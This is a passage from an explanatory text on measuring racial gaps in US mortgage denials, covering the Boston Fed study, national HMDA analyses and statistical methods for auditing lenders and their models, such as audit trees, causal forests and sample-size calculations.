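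It is more useful to ask how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain the gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, calculated this for denials of standard purchase loans. A missing factor that explained at least 2.9 percent of the remaining variation in both denial and race would be enough to erase the Black-White gap left after controlling for credit score, DTI and LTV. A factor as closely related to denial and race as credit score is would not be enough, but one twice as strong would. Cash reserves are a plausible candidate, given the racial gap in wealth, but they would have to be more closely related to denial and race than credit score is.

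This answers only part of the objection. Several missing factors could together have the effect of one strong factor, and a factor that explained all the remaining variation in denials would need to explain only about 0.09 percent of the remaining variation in race to erase the gap. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev do not claim to have found discrimination. Their calculation also covers the whole market, so it cannot show whether any particular lender discriminated.

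Chernin and colleagues are probably right that a denial gap in HMDA data should not by itself decide a case against one lender, but it can be a good reason to demand the information missing from the data, most of which the lender has. At the invented lender, an examiner could pull the files of the 280 low scorers with a DTI above 36 and up to 45 and compare the 170 denials with the 110 approvals. The files would show whether the denied applicants had bankruptcies or missing documents, and also that every denied property was in area Z.

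## What lending records show about race and denial

For decades, researchers comparing denial rates in mortgage records have found a racial gap that remains after controlling for credit history and debt. The measured gap has become smaller. It was 6 to 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants combined in Boston in 1990, and about 2 points for Black applicants across the US in 2018 and 2019. It is still uncertain how much of the 2-point gap is discrimination, and how much discrimination the controls hide.

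### Boston, 1990

HMDA records originally covered only the loans that lenders made. In 1989 Congress required lenders to also report each applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the application was approved. The first release of this data, in October 1991, showed that lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. According to the Boston Fed (2020), lenders responded that the records left out credit histories, debts and loan-to-value ratios, and that these explained the difference.

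For *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992), Munnell, Browne and two other economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston asked lenders for the missing information. They wrote to the 131 lenders in the area that had received at least 25 applications and requested 38 more facts about every Black and Hispanic applicant and a random sample of 3,300 White applicants. These included late payments, bankruptcies, savings, seniority at work and whether a private insurer had refused to cover the loan. Each file took a lender about an hour. After dropping refinancings, withdrawn applications and incomplete records, the economists had 3,062 applications, 722 of them from Black or Hispanic applicants.

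Lenders denied 28.1 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3 percent of the White ones. Among approved applicants, the median White household had $93,000 in net wealth and the median Black or Hispanic household had $39,000. Munnell and colleagues fitted a logit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of denial, and then added race. They estimated that lenders would have denied 17 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants with the same characteristics as White applicants, compared with 11 percent of White applicants. In the journal version, Munnell, Tootell and colleagues (1996) again found that race played an important role. Bhutta and colleagues put the gap left after controlling for other factors in that version at about 8 percentage points.

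Munnell and colleagues concluded that the gap arose because lenders excused flaws more readily for White applicants. Lenders approved 97 percent of minority applicants with unblemished files, but fewer than one in five borrowers of any race had such a file, and more than half of the applications exceeded a standard guideline for housing costs or total debt. Lenders could excuse such a flaw if they saw a compensating strength.

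This bias is hard to see in any one lender's files. The denied Black and Hispanic applicants generally had weaker files than the denied White applicants, so an examiner could find a legitimate-looking reason for nearly every denial. The pattern emerged only when the economists pooled thousands of applications. Chernin and colleagues recommend that examiners read individual files after a regression, but this may explain a particular denial while missing the flaws that a lender forgave in another applicant's file.

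### The dispute over the Boston data

The study drew fierce criticism, and one critic hinted that it was deliberately fraudulent. Two of the economists, Browne and Tootell, published a long reply in 1995.

Some critics said the data contained errors. The researchers had not been allowed to see the loan files and relied on what lenders sent, although they asked lenders to check any values that looked unusual. The process also turned up mistakes in the original records, including those of a suburban bank that had coded 51 White applicants as Hispanic. Browne and Tootell replied that most of the alleged errors were not errors and that the real ones did not affect the results. The Boston Fed had released a version of the data in 1993, so critics could rerun the analysis. Browne and Tootell report that alternative models almost always still showed an effect of race, unless the analyst split the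 sample in a way that removed most of the minority denials.

Others looked for missing variables. In American Banker's *Critique of Boston Lending Study Missed the Mark*, an exchange between Browne and the economist Mark Zandi, Zandi pointed to falling house prices. He said 60 percent of the Black and Hispanic applicants lived in Suffolk County, where prices of cheaper homes fell by nearly 20 percent in 1990 while prices of expensive homes barely moved. A lender might reasonably worry about collateral that was losing value. Browne and Tootell replied that their regressions already reflected local conditions through several measures, including loan-to-value ratios, house price growth and neighborhood foreclosure rates. The 1996 version addresses the objection more directly because it includes an indicator for each neighborhood, and so compares applicants who wanted to buy in the same area.

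The survey asked lenders whether each applicant's credit history met their guidelines, but the researchers left the answers out of their regression. When critics added them, the effect of race shrank by about one standard error, though it remained statistically significant. Browne and Tootell objected that lenders had answered after deciding the application. Some had recorded denied applicants with almost no credit problems as failing the guidelines, and the answers depended on debt and loan size, which have nothing to do with credit history. Race also strongly predicted the answers. Controlling for any judgment or explanation that a lender records after the decision can therefore hide the bias an auditor is looking for.

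A more technical objection was that negotiation could distort the estimated effect of race. An applicant who learns that a denial is likely may offer a larger down payment, so the loan terms partly depend on the expected decision. Browne and Tootell replaced the actual loan-to-value ratio with one predicted from income, work experience and the other variables, and the effect of race remained significant. They also doubted that many buyers could negotiate this way, because half of the recent home buyers in a national survey had less than about $1,040 in liquid assets.

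The Boston results have held up fairly well against these objections, partly because few later studies have had such detailed files. But the results describe one city in 1990, when people rather than automated systems made most underwriting decisions.

### Comparing applicants without credit scores

In 2021 The Markup, a US news outlet, published an investigation of racial disparities in 2019 mortgage applications. It used public HMDA records, which by then included debt and loan-to-value ratios but not credit scores. Industry groups objected, as Boston's lenders had 30 years earlier, that the missing information could explain the disparities. The Housing Center at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also published a critique, which Bhutta and colleagues list among the studies that use later defaults to look for discrimination.

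Bhutta and colleagues had the confidential records, which include credit scores, so their results help show how strong the objection is. The table starts with all 9.7 million applications that met their basic criteria, and each row adds controls to the row above.

| Controls | Black-White denial gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| County and month, loan amount, income, co-applicant | 8.4 |
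| Credit score | 5.0 |
| Combinations of credit score, LTV and DTI | 3.2 |
| Lender | 2.7 |
| Census tract | 2.3 |

The second row uses roughly the controls available to researchers before 2018. Adding the credit score alone removes 3.4 of the remaining 8.4 points. The Markup had debt and loan-to-value ratios but no credit scores, so no row matches its analysis. Still, the industry was right that a missing score can greatly inflate the residual gap, though adding the score does not eliminate it. The 3.2-point gap in the fourth row equals the estimate that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev reached separately for standard purchase loans.

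The last row is a rough test for redlining. If many lenders had a rule like the invented lender's limit in area Z, comparing applicants within the same census tract would remove much of the gap. It removes only 0.4 points, so address-based rules seem to explain little of the national gap. One lender with such a rule could still easily go unnoticed in an average over millions of applications.

### Nine million applications in 2018 and 2019

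Bhutta and colleagues' main analysis, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, used 8,975,213 of these applications. All were for 30-year fixed-rate loans within the size limits of the government programs and had gone through DU, LPA or the FHA's scorecard. Applications that never reach an automated system are very likely to be denied, and a larger share of them come from minority applicants, but with full controls the gap was nearly the same with and without them.

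The gap between the 18 and 8 percent denial rates given in the first section was 9.1 points before rounding. On average, Black applicants had a credit score of 685, compared with 726 for White applicants. They also wanted to borrow a larger share of the property's value (91 percent against 83) and had more debt relative to income (43 percent against 38). Bhutta and colleagues then estimated in two steps how much of the gap remained.

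In the first step they compared applicants with the same automated recommendation for the same kind of loan, and the gap fell to 4.3 points. In the second step they also compared applicants in the same combination of narrow credit score, LTV and DTI bands. Most credit score bands were 10 points wide, and each percentage point of DTI between 30 and 60 percent had its own band. They added controls for income, loan amount, co-applicants, lender, county and month, and the gap fell to 2.0 points.

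| Comparison with White applicants (gap in points) | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' denials, no controls | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' denials, same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' denials, full controls | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Automated systems' negative recommendations, no controls | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Automated systems' negative recommendations, full controls | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

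A gap of 2 percentage points among 676,171 Black applicants amounts to about 13,500 extra denials over the two years. The gap is about a quarter of the 8 points that Bhutta and colleagues attribute to the Boston study. They credit the drop mainly to better compliance with fair lending law, since both studies controlled for detailed financial information. Part of the drop may come from other differences between the studies, because the Boston study covered one city and combined Black and Hispanic applicants.

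The residual gap appears both when the automated system recommended approval and when it recommended against it. Lenders denied about 7 percent of the applications recommended for approval, and the Black-White gap among these was 1.8 points with full controls. They denied about 60 percent of the applications the system recommended against, where the gap was 3.0 points. Lenders were thus more likely to override the system to deny Black applicants and to approve White applicants. An auditor who checks only denials of applicants recommended for approval would miss the unequal treatment of those the system recommended against.

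### Testing for risk that the records omit

The 2-point gap may reflect discrimination or factors that lenders could see and the researchers could not, such as cash reserves. Bhutta and colleagues looked for evidence of such factors in the recommendations of automated systems. These systems don't receive race or neighborhood, but they use factors that HMDA records leave out. If they recommend against Black applicants more often than White applicants who look identical in the records, the two groups must differ in at least one of those factors.

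With full controls, the systems gave Black applicants a negative recommendation 1.5 percentage points more often. This difference grew as credit scores fell, and the gap in lenders' denials that remained after controls was also widest among applicants with low scores. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the systems' gap was close to zero, so this kind of unseen risk cannot easily explain why lenders denied them more often.

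The 2.0 figure already compares applicants with the same recommendation, so it would be wrong to subtract 1.5 from it and attribute only the remaining half point to lenders. But a recommendation is close to a yes or no, and two applicants who both pass can have very different savings. If a lender sets its own savings requirement, that difference can still affect its decisions.

To see whether it did, Bhutta and colleagues estimated the residual gap and the strictness of each of the 100 largest lenders. A lender's strictness is how much more or less often it denied White applicants than other lenders did, given the same recorded characteristics. They measured it on White applicants alone so that any bias against minority applicants could not affect it.

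If unseen risk explains the residual gaps, stricter lenders should have larger ones. Suppose that, among applicants who look the same in the records, 10 percent of White applicants and 14 percent of Black applicants have less than two months of mortgage payments in savings. A lender that ignores savings would have no residual gap. A lender that rejects everyone below that line would deny 10 percent of White applicants and 14 percent of Black applicants, a residual gap of 4 points, without ever considering race.

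Stricter lenders tended to have larger residual gaps. The correlation with strictness was 0.63 for the Black-White gap, 0.65 for the Asian-White gap, and 0.5 for the Hispanic-White gap. The average Black-White residual gap was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third. Chance errors in the estimates would tend to hide this pattern, because a lender that happened to deny unusually many White applicants would look strict and have a smaller gap.

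Bhutta and colleagues found that strict lenders' applicants had, if anything, slightly better credit scores, and that the automated systems' unexplained gap was about the same at strict and lenient lenders. This suggests that strict lenders did not attract riskier applicants. They also tracked government-backed loans from 48 lenders. Fewer borrowers at the stricter lenders fell 60 days behind within a year, even among loans with similar credit scores, debt and loan-to-value ratios, so the extra requirements seem to have screened out some real risk.

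Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point residual gap overstates the role of disparate treatment. That seems right on average, but their test does not rule out discrimination. A lender that relies heavily on its underwriters' judgment might deny more White applicants and also judge Black applicants more harshly, which would produce the same correlation. The repayment data cannot rule this out either, because they do not identify borrowers by race. The correlation of 0.63 also means that strictness accounts for only about 40 percent of the variation in the residual gap across lenders. The rest could come from chance, other unseen factors or discrimination.

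### Differences between lenders

At least 85 of the 100 largest lenders had a residual gap above zero for each of the three minority groups, and at least ten had a gap of 4 points or more, so the national average of 2 points is a poor guide to any one lender. Investigators could start with lenders whose gap is much larger than expected for their strictness. A savings rule that applies to everyone may explain a 4-point gap at a strict lender, but it is less likely to explain the same gap at a lenient one.

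With full controls, the Black-White denial gap was 3.9 percentage points at fintech lenders, which handle more of the process online, and 2.0 points at other lenders. Bhutta and colleagues take this as evidence against biased underwriters, because they expected a gap caused by biased human judgment to be smaller at fintech lenders. An auditor of algorithms might take it as a reason to examine the fintech lenders' models, because a lender's own system can contain proxies or overlays that DU does not. The comparison cannot show which interpretation is right.

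Two other tests also did not show clear evidence of prejudice. Residual gaps were no larger in counties where a few lenders dominated and faced less competition. They were larger in areas where people made more racially charged Google searches, but the automated systems' gaps were larger there too, which suggests that unseen risk differed more by race in those areas.

### Unequal treatment before and after the decision

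Bhutta and colleagues used other data to try to measure some of the unequal treatment that denial records can miss. To see whether lenders discouraged minority applicants, they compared the number of credit checks for mortgages in mid-2020 with the number of formal applications. Black borrowers were, if anything, slightly more likely than White borrowers to apply after a credit check, while Hispanic borrowers were less likely. The credit check data covered only people who already had a mortgage, so the comparison provides little evidence about first-time buyers. It would also miss anyone whom a loan officer turned away before running a credit check.

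Researchers also checked whether lenders understated minority applicants' incomes. In a national survey of people who had recently taken out a mortgage, 38 percent of Black borrowers and 39 percent of White borrowers reported an income in a higher bracket than their lender had recorded. The survey did not include applicants whom lenders had denied.

The same survey did find unequal service. Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than White borrowers with similar loans and finances to say that processing delays had made them redo paperwork. About 21 percent of all borrowers reported this. Black borrowers were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to have had their closing date postponed.

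Poor service could also help explain some denials. Lenders must give a reason for each denial, and for all three minority groups, a substantial part of the residual gap came from denials attributed to "verification" or "incomplete application". An applicant whose loan officer does not follow up on a missing pay stub may be denied, and the record would not show why the pay stub was missing. A sizable part of the Black-White residual gap came from denials attributed to credit history or DTI, even after controlling for credit score and DTI. This may not reflect discrimination, because a lender can cite one reason when several contributed, and a credit score does not capture everything in a credit history. But Bhutta and colleagues suggest that regulators look more closely at lenders that cite credit history more often for minority applicants than for White applicants with identical scores.

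### What the 2 points leave out

Bhutta and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment, and they say that whether lenders' rules are justified is beyond their paper's scope. Their 2-point estimate therefore does not measure disparate impact, which could be larger.

The automated systems alone produced a gap of 8.5 points without using race or neighborhood. Comparing applicants with the same recommendation removes that gap from the estimate, whatever caused it. If one of the systems gave too much weight to a factor that penalizes Black applicants and predicts default poorly, the harm would be part of the 8.5 points and leave the residual gap unchanged. Outside researchers cannot review DU and LPA for compliance with fair lending law, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, does so every quarter, according to Bhutta and colleagues, who cite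 a 2021 order.

Lenders' overlays, which are their own limits on recorded characteristics such as credit score and debt, raise the same problem. The second step of the analysis, which cut the gap from 4.3 points to 2.0, controlled for these limits. A lender that required a score of 640 where the government program accepted 580 would look neutral in the final estimate as long as it applied the limit to everyone. Whether the limit is justified depends partly on who bears the loss when a borrower defaults. Bhutta and colleagues note that the government takes most of the credit risk on these loans, which weakens the case for stricter standards. But they also argue that an overlay that reduces defaults could be defended as a business necessity, and stricter lenders did have fewer late borrowers.

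The same lending records can support a modest estimate of disparate treatment but provide almost no evidence about disparate impact. To investigate disparate impact, an auditor would have to start from the larger racial gaps in denial and examine each rule that produces them.

### How much the estimate depends on the analyst

Elzayn and colleagues examined how much the answer depends on the choice of controls and model. They started with 415.3 million HMDA records filed from 2004 to 2023 and kept about 212 million approved or denied applications for first mortgages. They also linked some approved loans to later payment records to test fairness in repayment.

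They started without controls, then added loan purpose, loan amount, income and whether there was a co-applicant. Next they added credit score, DTI, LTV and loan length, which are available from 2018, followed by the automated recommendation and, in one version, the county. Some versions of the model assumed that each control had a linear effect, and others divided each control into 20 bands. The last version was the gradient-boosted model described in the previous section, with race switched on and off.

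In every estimate, lenders denied Black applicants more often than comparable White applicants, though the largest estimate was more than six times the tree-based one. The gap tended to shrink as the controls became richer and the models more flexible. Bhutta and colleagues' estimates cover almost as wide a range, from 11.6 points with no controls to 2.0 with full controls. The wide range therefore comes from the question itself rather than from one team's choices.

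Elzayn and colleagues do not say whether the gap shrinks because the added controls capture legitimate information or because they introduce included-variable bias. Either would produce the same trend. Controlling for the automated recommendation could also do either. That control is appropriate when testing whether underwriters treated people differently after seeing the recommendation, but not when investigating the system itself.

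They note that if a lender's rule is a simple weighted sum, a regulator can check for unequal treatment by testing whether race adds anything to it. But they warn that when the lender uses a complex model with many inputs, such as a tree-based model, the regulator has to choose its own flexible model, and that choice affects the result.

### Denial rates up to 2023

Elzayn and colleagues found that, without controls, the gap between Black and White denial rates was fairly stable from 2004 to 2016 and then narrowed over the last six years of their data, which end in 2023. The approval ratio, which is the approval rate of Black applicants divided by that of White applicants, also stayed above 80 percent in recent years for the first time in their series.

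The racial gap in mortgage lending seems to have narrowed more when measured by approvals than by denials. In the original 1990 Boston reports, lenders approved 69 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 89 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 78 percent. In Bhutta and colleagues' national data for 2018 and 2019, they approved 82 percent of Black applicants and 92 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 89 percent. Lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants 2.8 times as often as White applicants in the Boston reports, and they denied Black applicants more than twice as often in the national data. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different places, groups and kinds of loans.

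Elzayn and colleagues also found that, for applications filed from 2018 to 2021, lenders denied Black applicants at a higher rate than White applicants in all 50 states and Washington, D.C.

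## Subgroup analysis: finding where a gap is concentrated

The invented lender's residual gap of 10 points is an average, and all of it comes from a 50-point gap among low scorers with a DTI above 36 and up to 45. The tree's split on location affects only these applicants. An auditor who reports only the average understates the harm to this group and doesn't show which rule to examine.

### Testing one group

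The group has 280 members. The lender denied 150 of the 200 Black applicants (75 percent) and 20 of the 80 White applicants (25 percent). A two-proportion test measures how far this gap is from what chance would produce if the lender denied both races at the same rate:

z = (p_B − p_W) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_B + 1/n_W)].

Here p_B and p_W are the two denial rates, n_B and n_W are the numbers of applicants, and p is the denial rate of the whole group, 170/280 or 0.607. The denominator is 0.065, so z is 0.5/0.065, or about 7.7. By chance alone, z would fall outside ±1.96 5 percent of the time, and a z as large as 7.7 would occur less than once in a trillion tries. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 39 to 61 percentage points.

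This test was easy because the bands match the lender's own debt limits of 36 and 45. An outside auditor would not know those limits or that credit score and debt were the right inputs to combine.

### Growing an audit tree

A program can search for the group by growing an audit tree. It works like the program that grows a lender's tree, but it looks for cuts that widen the racial gap in denials instead of cuts that separate defaulted loans from the rest. It keeps the cut that creates the group with the widest gap and repeats the search inside that group. If the first cut falls at a credit score of 680, the search continues like this:

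| Group | Applicants | Black denial rate | White denial rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | 27.5% | 10% | 17.5 |
| Score below 680 | 700 | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Score below 680, DTI above 36 | 420 | 83.3% | 50% | 33.3 |
| Score below 680, DTI above 36 and up to 45 | 280 | 75% | 25% | 50 |

Location causes the gap, but the program never cuts on it. Among low scorers, the lender denied 60 percent of applicants of each race in area Z and 20 percent of each elsewhere, so a cut on location would make the gap vanish. An audit tree therefore finds the people affected but may miss the cause. The auditor has to look for the cause separately, by checking which other inputs shrink the gap among the 280 applicants.

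*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) is a tool that does both steps. It grows a tree on one part of the data, ignores groups of fewer than 100 people, and tests the remaining groups on the other part. It reports a group only if the gap there is wider than in the larger groups that contain it. The user can then name a factor that might explain the gap, and the tool recalculates the gap among people who share that factor. In data on 1973 graduate admissions, for example, Berkeley admitted 32 percent of women and 48 percent of men. When the tool compared applicants to the same department, the overall gap was no longer significant, and the only department with a significant gap favored women. Naming location would also remove the gap at the invented lender, but this would not make the rule about Z legitimate.

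To check FairTest, Tramèr and colleagues planted ten disparities in data on about a million synthetic people. FairTest reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, but often missed weak ones in small groups. It reported no disparities other than the planted ones. They also tried it on online prices, health predictions, image labels and film recommendations, but not on credit.

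FairTest could miss a narrow rule in a lending model because of how it chooses cuts. It scores each cut by the average gap across the groups the cut creates, and it stops if no cut's average is larger than the gap it started from. All three cuts in the table would fail this test because each leaves one side with no gap. The cut at 680, for example, gives an average gap of 10 points, down from 17.5 before the cut. Other cuts might still lead the program to part of the affected group, but an auditor looking for a narrow rule should score each cut by the group with the largest gap.

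### Testing on data the search has not used

A program that tries hundreds of ways to split applicants into groups will find some group with a wide gap even at a lender that treats everyone alike. Because the program picked the group for its gap, testing the group on the same records would make the gap look more certain than it is. Auditors avoid this by growing the tree on a random half of the file and measuring the gaps on the other half. Following the economists Susan Athey and Guido Imbens, *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) explains that the estimate for each group is right on average, whatever the tree's size or shape, as long as the second half played no part in choosing the groups.

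At the invented lender, the unused half would contain about 140 of the 280 applicants, with 75 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 40 White applicants denied. The z-score falls from 7.7 to 5.5, which is still very strong evidence of a gap. Weaker findings often fail this step. When Tramèr and colleagues simulated a retailer's location-based discounts, FairTest found 224 candidate groups, but only 100 passed the test on fresh data.

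Splitting the file also makes it harder to find the right group. *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026) simulated small randomized trials with 100 participants. In one setting, a tree grown on all the data closely matched the true first split 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.4 percent for a tree grown on half. The chance of both finding the split and getting a significant result differed less, at 51.1 percent with all the data and 45.0 percent with half. An auditor with a million applications can split the file and still have enough data, but one with a few hundred may need methods that use all the data and correct for the search.

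Follow-up questions need fresh data too, because the first results prompted them. FairTest users state in advance how many rounds of testing they plan, and the tool sets aside a separate part of the data for each.

A different kind of audit tree looks for groups in which a model's predictions are unusually inaccurate. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) sorts people by an input such as age and adds up the prediction errors in that order, after subtracting the average error. If the model is equally accurate at every age, the running total stays near zero. If the total moves too far from zero, the program splits the group at the age where it was furthest away. This tests all the cut points at once, without first sorting people into age bands. It also distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low from predictions that are erratic. But the method requires the actual outcomes, and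 a lender never learns whether the people it denied would have repaid, so a mortgage auditor could use it only on approved loans.

### Clustering, and a study of Chicago

Clustering sorts applicants into groups with similar finances, without using race or the lender's decisions. The auditor then compares denial rates by race inside each cluster. Because clustering ignores the decisions, the auditor can test for gaps on the same records used to form the clusters. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that the clusters aren't chosen to reveal gaps. If all the invented lender's low scorers fell into one cluster, the auditor would find a 20-point gap and miss the 50-point gap in a smaller group within it.

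*Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, June 2026) applied clustering and a form of pattern mining to 103,481 applications in the Chicago area from the 2023 HMDA data. Lenders had denied 38.6 percent of the Black applicants and 20.9 percent of the White ones. The study dropped about a fifth of the approved and denied applications because they lacked the applicant's race, sex or ethnicity.

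The pattern mining used 11 labels for each application, including race, sex, income band and debt band, to find combinations that often went with denial. It kept a rule only if at least 10 percent of all applications fit it and lenders had denied at least half of the applicants it described. Three denial rules remained, all based on high debt, and none included race. Lenders had denied 67.2 percent of applicants with a high debt-to-income ratio, 2.8 times the overall rate.

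Rathod and colleagues rightly do not take this as evidence that race played no part. Denied Black applicants made up only about 6 percent of the file, so no rule linking Black applicants to denial could have reached the 10 percent minimum. The invented lender would pass the same test, since the 150 Black applicants it denied over their address are 7.5 percent of its 2,000 applicants. An auditor who mines for patterns should set the minimum well below the share of the smallest group of concern and correct for the larger number of rules this produces.

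The study sorted 99,524 applications into five clusters by income, loan amount, DTI and LTV. It then compared approval rates by race, ethnicity and sex across 45 cluster-group pairs. It flagged the ten pairs with an approval ratio below 0.80, all of which involved race.

| Cluster (averages) | Group | Applicants in group | Group's denial rate | White denial rate | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
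| High debt (DTI 63.6) | Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 34 | 94.1% | 76.8% | 0.25 |
| High debt (DTI 63.6) | Black | 2,372 | 84.9% | 76.8% | 0.65 |
| Small loans relative to property value (LTV 42.7) | Black | 2,146 | 44.8% | 20.3% | 0.69 |
| Upper-middle income ($225,000) | Black | 1,301 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 0.82 (not flagged) |

The lowest ratio is the least reliable. Lenders approved two of the 34 Pacific Islander applicants, when about eight approvals would have matched the White rate. A result at least this low would occur by chance about 0.8 percent of the time. With 45 comparisons, the significance cutoff for each should be closer to 0.1 percent, so this result would not be statistically significant. Five of the ten flagged groups had fewer than 100 members, and three had more than 1,000. The gap for Black applicants with low LTVs is far too large to be due to chance.

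The approval ratio can also make a smaller gap look worse than a larger one when comparing clusters. An 8-point gap among applicants with high debt failed the ratio test, while a 16-point gap among applicants with upper-middle incomes passed. Lenders approved so few applicants with high debt that a small difference in points changed the ratio a lot. An auditor should report the gap in points next to the ratio.

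Even the solid findings do not establish discrimination. Black and White applicants in the same cluster have only roughly similar finances, so differences in debt or LTV may still explain some of the gap among applicants with low LTVs. Rathod and colleagues go too far when they write that the clustering inputs cannot explain it. The public data also lack credit scores, as they acknowledge, and Bhutta and colleagues found that scores explain a large part of the national gap. The study is most useful for deciding which loan files to review first.

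### Estimating a gap for each applicant

A causal forest estimates how an effect varies from person to person, for example which patients benefit most from a drug. In a lending audit, race takes the place of the drug and denial is the outcome. The forest grows hundreds of trees on random parts of the loan file, choosing splits that separate applicants who face a wide gap from those who face a narrow one. To estimate the gap for one applicant, it compares the denial rates of Black and White applicants who land in the same leaves as that applicant, giving more weight to those who do so more often.

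The tree ensemble that Elzayn and colleagues used can also estimate a gap for each applicant, by switching race on and off. But its trees learn to predict denial and may never split on race in a small group. A causal forest instead chooses splits where the gap itself differs. With credit score and DTI as inputs, it should estimate a gap of about 50 points for most of the 280 applicants at the invented lender and near zero for most others. Around DTIs of 36 and 45, the estimates would fall between these values because neighbors fall on both sides of the limit. If the auditor added location as an input, the estimates would drop to about zero for all applicants.

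Despite its name, a causal forest can't establish causation from lending records, because omitted factors can bias it as they can any other comparison. The forest also needs Black and White applicants who resemble each other. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) describes New York's conventional purchase applications for 2022, which came from 82,721 White and 6,744 Black applicants. White applicants were buying in census tracts that averaged 27 percent minority residents, and Black applicants in tracts that averaged 58 percent. If the auditor includes the tract in the forest, some applicants will have few comparable applicants of the other race, and their estimates will be unreliable.

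Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo (2015), in *The Sorted Effects Method*, use a simpler approach. They estimate a gap for each applicant from an ordinary regression, sort the estimates, and describe the applicants at each end. In 2,380 of the Boston applications from 1990, lenders denied Black applicants 5.3 percentage points more often on average after controls, but the estimated gaps ranged from zero to about 15 points. Among the tenth of applicants with the widest gaps, 45 percent had a public record of credit problems, such as a bankruptcy, compared with 5 percent of the tenth with the narrowest. The widest-gap group also had more debt (39 percent of income against 25) and was more often single (59 percent against 11).

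Much of this range comes from the form of the regression. A logit with one race term multiplies every applicant's odds of denial by the same factor. A factor of 2 would raise a 2 percent chance of denial to 3.9 percent and a 40 percent chance to 57 percent. The estimated gap is therefore always widest for borderline applicants, even if the actual gap was widest in some other group. The result is plausible for Boston, where Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders excused flaws more readily for White applicants, but this regression could not have detected a rule like the one about Z.

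### The price of searching

A test can miss a real gap if the group is too small. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for how many people an audit needs. With equal numbers of Black and White applicants, the number needed in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p_W(1 − p_W) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_W)².

Here a is 1.96 for a test at the usual 5 percent significance level, and b is 0.84 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. To detect a gap between denial rates of 10 percent for White applicants and 15 percent for Black applicants, the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 applicants of each race.

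An auditor who tests 20 subgroups at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm at a fair lender, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so the auditor tests each subgroup at the 0.25 percent level. This raises the critical value a to 3.02, and the auditor needs about 1,300 Black and 1,300 White applicants in each subgroup. If the auditor used half the file to grow an audit tree, the full file needs twice as many.

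The first few tests raise the required sample size more than later ones do. Going from 20 subgroups to 115 raises it only from about 1,300 to 1,650 applicants of each race. The size of the gap matters much more. About 23 applicants of each race are enough to detect denial rates of 25 and 75 percent, as in the invented lender's group, even after correcting for 20 tests. Searching subgroups is therefore a good way to find a severe rule that affects few people, but a poor way to find mild bias spread across many small groups.

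Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when subgroups overlap, because their results tend to be correlated. FairTest uses a variant called Holm-Bonferroni, which relaxes the cutoff after each significant result and never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, instead resample the data many times to calculate limits on each group's disparity that hold for all groups at once, even infinitely many. Their method can flag groups that a model treats worse and certify that a group's disparity is acceptably small.

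### Race and sex together

A lender can have no gap in denial rates by race or sex and still deny Black women far more often than Black men or White women. Suppose it denies 30 percent of Black women and White men, and 10 percent of Black men and White women, with equal numbers in each group. The denial rate is then 20 percent for Black applicants, White applicants, women and men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this fairness gerrymandering and note that it can happen by accident. *Black Loans Matter* (2020) makes the same point about lending. A subgroup can be large enough to create a legal risk for the lender but too small to change the result for its whole racial group.

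Repairs that close the gap between whole groups may leave gaps between subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that models adjusted with common fairness methods often pass when each characteristic is tested alone but fail when characteristics are combined. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking every combination is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary machine learning methods can often do it in practice. For race, sex and a few age bands, a computer can check every combination, and the main limit is the number of applicants.

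*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) used 2019 HMDA data from three large lenders to simulate a system in which denied applicants file complaints one at a time. The system checked 115 combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged a group when its share of the complaints was well above its share of applicants. In one version, every denied applicant complained and the threshold was 1.2 times a group's expected share. One of the tests flagged its first group after an average of 519 complaints. Members of that group were 1.65 times as likely as the average applicant to have a healthy debt-to-income ratio and still be denied. With a threshold of 1.8, the same test needed almost 10,000 complaints.

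The 115-fold correction added little to these waiting times, but the test takes longer to flag smaller groups, even when lenders treat them just as badly as larger ones. The delay is longest for the smallest combinations, which may be the ones that audits by race alone are most likely to miss.

### Small lenders

A small lender may not have enough applicants for any of these methods. Even with an unlimited number of White applicants, detecting a gap between denial rates of 10 and 15 percent takes about 400 Black applicants. A lender with 150 Black applicants a year could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, even before dividing them into subgroups. Lenders that make few mortgages also don't have to report credit scores and DTI under HMDA, so an outside auditor may lack the inputs that define the subgroups.

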